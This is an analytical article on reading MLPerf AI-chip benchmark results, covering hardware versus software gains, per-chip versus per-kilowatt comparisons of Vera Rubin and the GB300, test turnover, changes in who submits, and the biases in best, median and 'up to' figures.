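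On Qwen3-VL in Interactive, the GB300 rack handled three times as many queries per GPU in v6.1 as an eight-GPU B300 server. Both systems use the same generation of chip, so a buyer who replaced the server with the rack would see this gain per GPU without moving to a newer generation, though tuning may explain part of it.

A new chip's software is also immature at launch, so the first measured gain over the previous generation should understate the hardware improvement. Koparkar (2026) makes this argument for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* and expects Vera Rubin's performance to keep climbing. The GB300 results give the argument little support, since the chip's Offline lead over the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1 was larger at its debut than a year later. But the GB300 is similar enough to the GB200 to share most of its software from the start. Vera Rubin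 differs more from its predecessor, so it could gain more from later software work.

Evidence from outside the chip companies is of limited help in separating chip gains from software gains. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* concluded that serving software and the links between chips affect results as much as the silicon does. That is reasonable as a generalization, but the share clearly varies with the pair of chips and the scenario. Measuring it properly would require running old and new software on both chips, with the same operator and system size. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe an open-source benchmark that could supply some of the data, since outsiders can inspect and rerun its tests. However, its published curves compare the speed of whole systems, so they don't separate chip from software on their own.

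The imperfect split between hardware and software gains is good enough for many purposes. An operator who wants to know how much replacing GB300s would help today needs the throughput ratio between the two generations, whatever its causes. Forecasting is harder because it requires knowing which part of the gain will recur.

### How the measure changes the answer

All the ratios so far divide throughput by the number of chips. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark, shows how much the results depend on that choice. It sends requests to a running service and records throughput and response speed at many levels of load. Version 1.0, from November 2026, uses multi-step coding and business tasks.

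NVIDIA compared Vera Rubin and the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model, and required an average of at least 50 tokens per second for each user. These are the two results NVIDIA chose, with ratios worked out from them:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
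| Power (kW) | 100.89 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 | 11 |
| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.90 |

NVIDIA's headline figure is a gain of "over 10x" per kilowatt. The gain per chip is two and a half times as large, because NVIDIA assigned 3.15 kilowatts to each Vera Rubin chip and 1.25 kilowatts to each GB300. Both kilowatt figures are provisioned power, the supply set aside for the system rather than the electricity it drew.

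Both numbers are far above anything in MLPerf Inference v6.1, mostly because the two systems were under different loads. Vera Rubin was serving 32 requests per chip and the GB300 only one. Throughput per request was 12% lower on Vera Rubin, so the whole 28-fold gain comes from serving more requests at once. That helps an operator who must guarantee 50 tokens per second, but it does not mean that the chip does 28 times as much work when both systems can use large batches.

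The ratio also depends on where the requirement of 50 tokens per second falls among the runs that each company submitted. MLCommons (2026) explains that Endpoints plots results as steps, without drawing a line between measured points, because a system might never achieve the performance that such a line suggests. This keeps untested numbers out of the comparison, but it also means that a GB300 run averaging 49 tokens per second would not count, however many users it served. A lower requirement could therefore produce a very different ratio.

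NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin responds 3 to 5 times as fast across three models when both systems have the same number of requests in progress. In MLPerf Training v6.1, which measures how long systems take to train a model, Koparkar reports a gain of up to 2 times per GPU. The reported gain also varies with the measure for an older pair of chips, the GB300 and Hopper. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as Hopper on AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but delivers about 5 times the throughput per GPU on DeepSeek-R1.

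On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA publicized the Vera Rubin result on Kimi K3 while it was still awaiting peer review and could change. MLCommons had already verified the GB300 result.

Absolute figures from another benchmark can't be used to check this result. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* lists 4,579 tokens per second per GPU at the same 50 tokens per second per user, about 100 times the GB300's figure in Endpoints, even though the GB200 is the older chip. Differences in tuning can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The two benchmarks probably count tokens differently, perhaps because one counts both input and output tokens and the other counts only output tokens.

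## How changing tests and submitters affect the trend

Results are harder to compare over several years than between neighboring rounds because MLCommons retires tests and adds new ones. The table shows how long the main datacenter tests lasted.

| Test | Task | First round | Last round | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labeling images | v0.5 | v5.0 | 11 |
| BERT | Answering questions about a text | v0.7 | v4.1 | 9 |
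| DLRM | Recommending items to users | v0.7 | v3.0 | 6 |
| DLRM-DCNv2 | Recommending items to users | v3.1 | v5.1 | 5 |
| GPT-J | Summarizing news articles | v3.1 | v5.0 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Answering questions | v4.0 | In use in v6.1 | 6 so far |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, science and coding | v5.1 | In use in v6.1 | 3 so far |
| DLRMv3 | Recommending items to users | v6.0 | In use in v6.1 | 2 so far |

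ResNet-50 stayed in MLPerf Inference for more than five years, while GPT-J, the suite's first large language model, stayed for about a year and a half. The biggest single change came in v6.0, when four of the eleven datacenter tests were new and a fifth, DeepSeek-R1, gained an Interactive scenario. The four new tests had no earlier scores, so only the other seven could be compared with previous rounds.

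MLCommons changes the tests to keep up with the models people use. For v6.0, it cited the move toward more specialized and capable open models, and growing demand for fast answers from reasoning models. It also considers practical limits. David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, told AIwire (2023) that the first language test used a fairly small model because many organizations lacked the computing power or data for a very large one.

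### What replacement does to a trend line

When one test replaces another, there is usually no round in which both ran. GPT-J's last round was v5.0, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, arrived in v5.1. DLRMv3 likewise replaced DLRM-DCNv2 between v5.1 and v6.0. Linking the old and new results through a chip that ran the two tests in consecutive rounds would mix six months of software work into the comparison. GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens represents a different amount of text in each.

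Replacement can also make progress look faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that throughput on any new test rises 1.7 times by its second round, 1.2 times by its third and 1.1 times in each round after that. A test that lasts six rounds then has an average gain of

(1.7 × 1.2 × 1.1³)^(1/5) ≈ 1.22

per round. If MLCommons replaces the test after three rounds, the average is (1.7 × 1.2)^(1/2) ≈ 1.43. Compounded over four intervals, or about two years, the first rate gives 2.2 times and the second 4.2 times, although the engineers and chips are equally good in both cases. The real pattern is less regular, as the 9% gain on Llama 3.1 8B in its second round showed. But a trend built mainly from young tests probably contains more of the easy early gains than an operator with a settled workload would see.

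### New rules under an old name

A test can also change while keeping its name. The clearest recent case is speculative decoding, for which version 6.0 set MLPerf's first standard. It was allowed only in DeepSeek-R1's Interactive scenario. Entrants had to use the small prediction module that DeepSeek released with the model, guess three tokens ahead and consider one candidate at each step. MLCommons banned training the module further or converting its weights to a smaller number format.

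These restrictions matter because the speedup depends on how often the guesses are right. If each guess has a probability a of being right, provided the ones before it were, a single pass of the large model yields on average

1 + a + a² + a³

tokens. That is about 2.5 tokens when a is 0.7 and 3.4 when a is 0.9. An entrant who trained the module on text like the test questions could therefore get up to 36% more tokens per pass from the same chip, and the gain would tell a buyer nothing about other workloads.

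In an interview with taekim (*Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*), Dave Salvator, a director at NVIDIA, listed multi-token prediction among the sources of the company's v6.0 speedups. The rules allowed the technique only in the Interactive scenario, so it can't account for the GB300's 2.7-fold gain in the Server scenario.

Version 6.1 allows speculative decoding in two interactive tests, according to Digital Matters, which does not name them. DeepSeek-R1 is probably one, in which case its Interactive scores from v6.0 and v6.1 are comparable in this respect. Where v6.1 newly allows the technique, it may account for part of any gain since v6.0. The ratio of the v6.1 score to the v6.0 score is then an upper limit on what other improvements achieved, unless the submitter says it did not use speculative decoding. The rule does not affect Offline or Server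 scores.

### Who submits, and on which tests

No company has to enter MLPerf, and those that do can choose their tests, scenarios and system sizes. The number of submitters has grown, though not steadily:

| Round | Submitters |
|---|---|
| v0.5 (2019) | 14 |
| v2.1 (2022) | At least 21 |
| v5.1 (2025) | 27 |
| v6.0 (April 2026) | 24 |
| v6.1 (September 2026) | 30 |

Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, called that round's 24 organizations a record, but v5.1 had 27. Digital Today counted 23 companies and 451 results. Kanter named three newcomers among the 24, so at most 21 had also submitted to v5.1, and at least six of v5.1's 27 submitters did not return.

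The number of submitters has grown, but the number of chip designers has not. The 21 contributors that MLCommons (2022) named for v2.1 included at least six AI chip designers: NVIDIA, Intel, Qualcomm, Biren, Moffett and SAPEON. In v6.0, the accelerators came from only three companies, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Many of the other submitters were server makers and cloud companies running those chips.

The best-known absence is that of Google's TPU accelerator. Google submitted Trillium, a version of the TPU, in v5.0 but no TPU in v5.1 or v6.0. Google is on Kanter's list for v6.0, but as a cloud company running NVIDIA hardware; StorageReview counts it among NVIDIA's partners. For v6.1, HardverFokusz.hu mentioned only chips from AMD, NVIDIA and Intel, which suggests that the TPU was missing again.

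Google may have had a current chip to test despite its absence. In November 2026, Google (2026) announced ten results in MLPerf Training v6.1 from its newer Ironwood TPU and from NVIDIA GPUs. Some evidence on TPU inference also exists outside MLPerf, as SemiAnalysis has published a preview comparing Ironwood with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in its InferenceX benchmark. The record of best MLPerf scores includes only chips that someone chose to enter, so Google could have the lead without appearing in it.

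AMD did not submit DeepSeek-R1 results in v6.0. When taekim asked why, the company said it intended to submit results in the future. The 512-chip MI355X cluster that led the test in v6.1 may have belonged to a partner, because AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists only one multi-server entry, which ran GPT-OSS 120B on 72 chips, and credits partners with record results.

The cluster, whoever ran it, shows how a new entrant can raise the best score. It had 1.78 times as many chips as NVIDIA's 288-GPU systems, so it needed only a little over 56% of their throughput per chip to beat them. A chart of the highest total score would show a rise in v6.1 even if no chip had improved.

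Companies also choose which division to enter. In v5.1, AMD entered the MI355X on Llama 2 70B in the Open division, and only in the Offline scenario. But a separate AMD post describes the chip's 2.7-fold lead over the MI325X as a Server result. If 2.7 is an Offline ratio, the estimated 15% software gain on the MI355X between v5.1 and v6.0 compares two different scenarios and should be ignored. The ratio also compares the new chip using 4-bit numbers with the old one using 8-bit numbers.

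Only NVIDIA's platform had results on every model in v6.0. This makes its chips the easiest to follow over time, so most published same-chip gains are NVIDIA's. It is much less certain how typical these gains are of other companies' chips.

### Best scores and median scores

A few record systems affect the median score less than the best score. MLCommons said in its v5.0 release that the median Llama 2 70B score had doubled in a year, while the best score had risen 3.3 times. The ratio of the best score to the median therefore grew by a factor of 1.65. The 50% gain reported for v5.1 covered only the best systems, and for v6.0 Kanter again mentioned 50% gains by some systems.

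The median is less exposed to record-setting, but it depends heavily on who takes part. In this invented example, scores are in thousands of tokens per second, and every server has eight chips:

| System | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| A (old chips) | 10 | Not entered |
| B (old chips) | 12 | Not entered |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 40 |
| F (same server model as D) | Not entered | 30 |
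| G (same server model as D) | Not entered | 30 |
| **Median** | **20** | **30** |
| **Best** | **40** | **40** |

The median rises 50% although no system got faster, because two companies stopped entering old chips and two others bought a server that already existed. If the owner of system E then joins two of its servers and doubles its score to 80, the best score doubles and the median stays at 30.

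The median can also fall while every existing system improves. If all five systems from the earlier round become 20% faster and three small new entries score 8 each, the median drops from 20 to 13.2. Companies do submit small systems. Intel's v6.1 results included its Arc Pro B70 graphics card and a Xeon processor running without an accelerator.

This makes MLCommons' doubled median hard to interpret. The same release reported that Llama 2 70B submissions had grown 2.5 times in that year, so at least 60% of the v5.0 entries had no counterpart in v4.0. Some of the increase in the median surely came from faster software, and some from server makers moving to newer chips. The median fairly describes what submitters were running, but it doesn't measure how much any one system improved.

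### Price, power and tuning

MLPerf scores don't include prices, so they can't show whether faster hardware is better value. On DeepSeek-R1, for example, the GB300 is 29% faster than the GB200 in the Offline scenario, but each token costs more if the GB300's hourly rental price is over 29% higher. Digital Matters points out that any figure for cost per token comes from a vendor rather than MLCommons.

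Power data is optional and scarce. In v4.1, it covered only three systems, with 31 results in total, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024). A few scattered systems can't show a trend in throughput per watt, which would require power measurements from comparable systems in successive rounds.

Specialists also tune the submitted systems for one fixed workload. A customer who rents the same chip and runs it with default settings will usually get lower throughput, and a hosted service adds queues and rate limits. If submitters get better at tuning for the test, scores can rise faster than performance in ordinary use. Ordinary performance can also rise faster than scores when developers of open serving software build an improvement into the default settings.

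### "Up to" claims

Vendors usually announce the largest of several gains. In 2024, Intel's headline figure for its Xeon processors was a gain of up to 17 times over four years of MLPerf results, or about 2.0 times a year. This was the best case over several generations. The same announcement gave a gain of about 1.9 times over the previous generation, calculated as a geometric mean across tests.

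The highest of several ratios overstates the typical one, and this bias tends to grow with the number of tests and scenarios. A weak starting score on just one test can produce a large maximum. MLCommons invites submitters to add short statements about their results, and AIwire found that some of these were pure marketing. The Decoder observed that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each framed their v6.0 numbers around their own strengths. A geometric mean over all returning tests would be harder to manipulate, as long as the vendor lists every test it includes.

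### How well the benchmark answers these criticisms

Other submitters review each MLPerf entry before publication, and Shadi Saba, an executive at CoreWeave, told taekim that the results are verifiable and reproducible. AMD, for instance, publishes software images, model weights and instructions for repeating its v6.1 runs. These checks are a good answer to the suspicion that vendors invent or misreport scores. They also help with the tuning problem, because an operator with the same hardware can copy the settings. But peer review covers only submitted entries, so it can't supply a missing TPU result or correct a trend line that mixes different sets of systems.

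The case for changing the tests is also strong. If MLCommons had kept only the 2019 suite, it would have an unbroken seven-year series on labeling photographs and translating sentences, but almost no information about chatbots. Keeping the tests relevant means losing some continuity, though running old and new tests side by side for a round or two would reduce the loss.

Llama 2 70B offers a partial solution. It has appeared in six rounds, and Kanter called it the most popular test in v6.0, with as many as 24 submissions. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* describes how AMD used it in that round to compare the MI355X with NVIDIA's B200 and B300 and with its own older chips. With this many entries, an analyst can match systems across two rounds by submitter, chip, number of chips, scenario and accuracy target, then take the geometric mean of their gains.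 In the invented example above, this method correctly gives exactly 1.0.

Matching has its own bias, since companies are more likely to re-enter systems they have worked on. The Llama 2 70B test is also getting old. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits easily on one modern GPU, so it makes little use of the fast links that connect a rack. In CoreWeave's Server results, the GB300's lead over the GB200 was much smaller on this model than on GPT-OSS 120B. A matched series on Llama 2 70B can track software gains on a fixed workload, but it will probably understate what new racks add for larger models.
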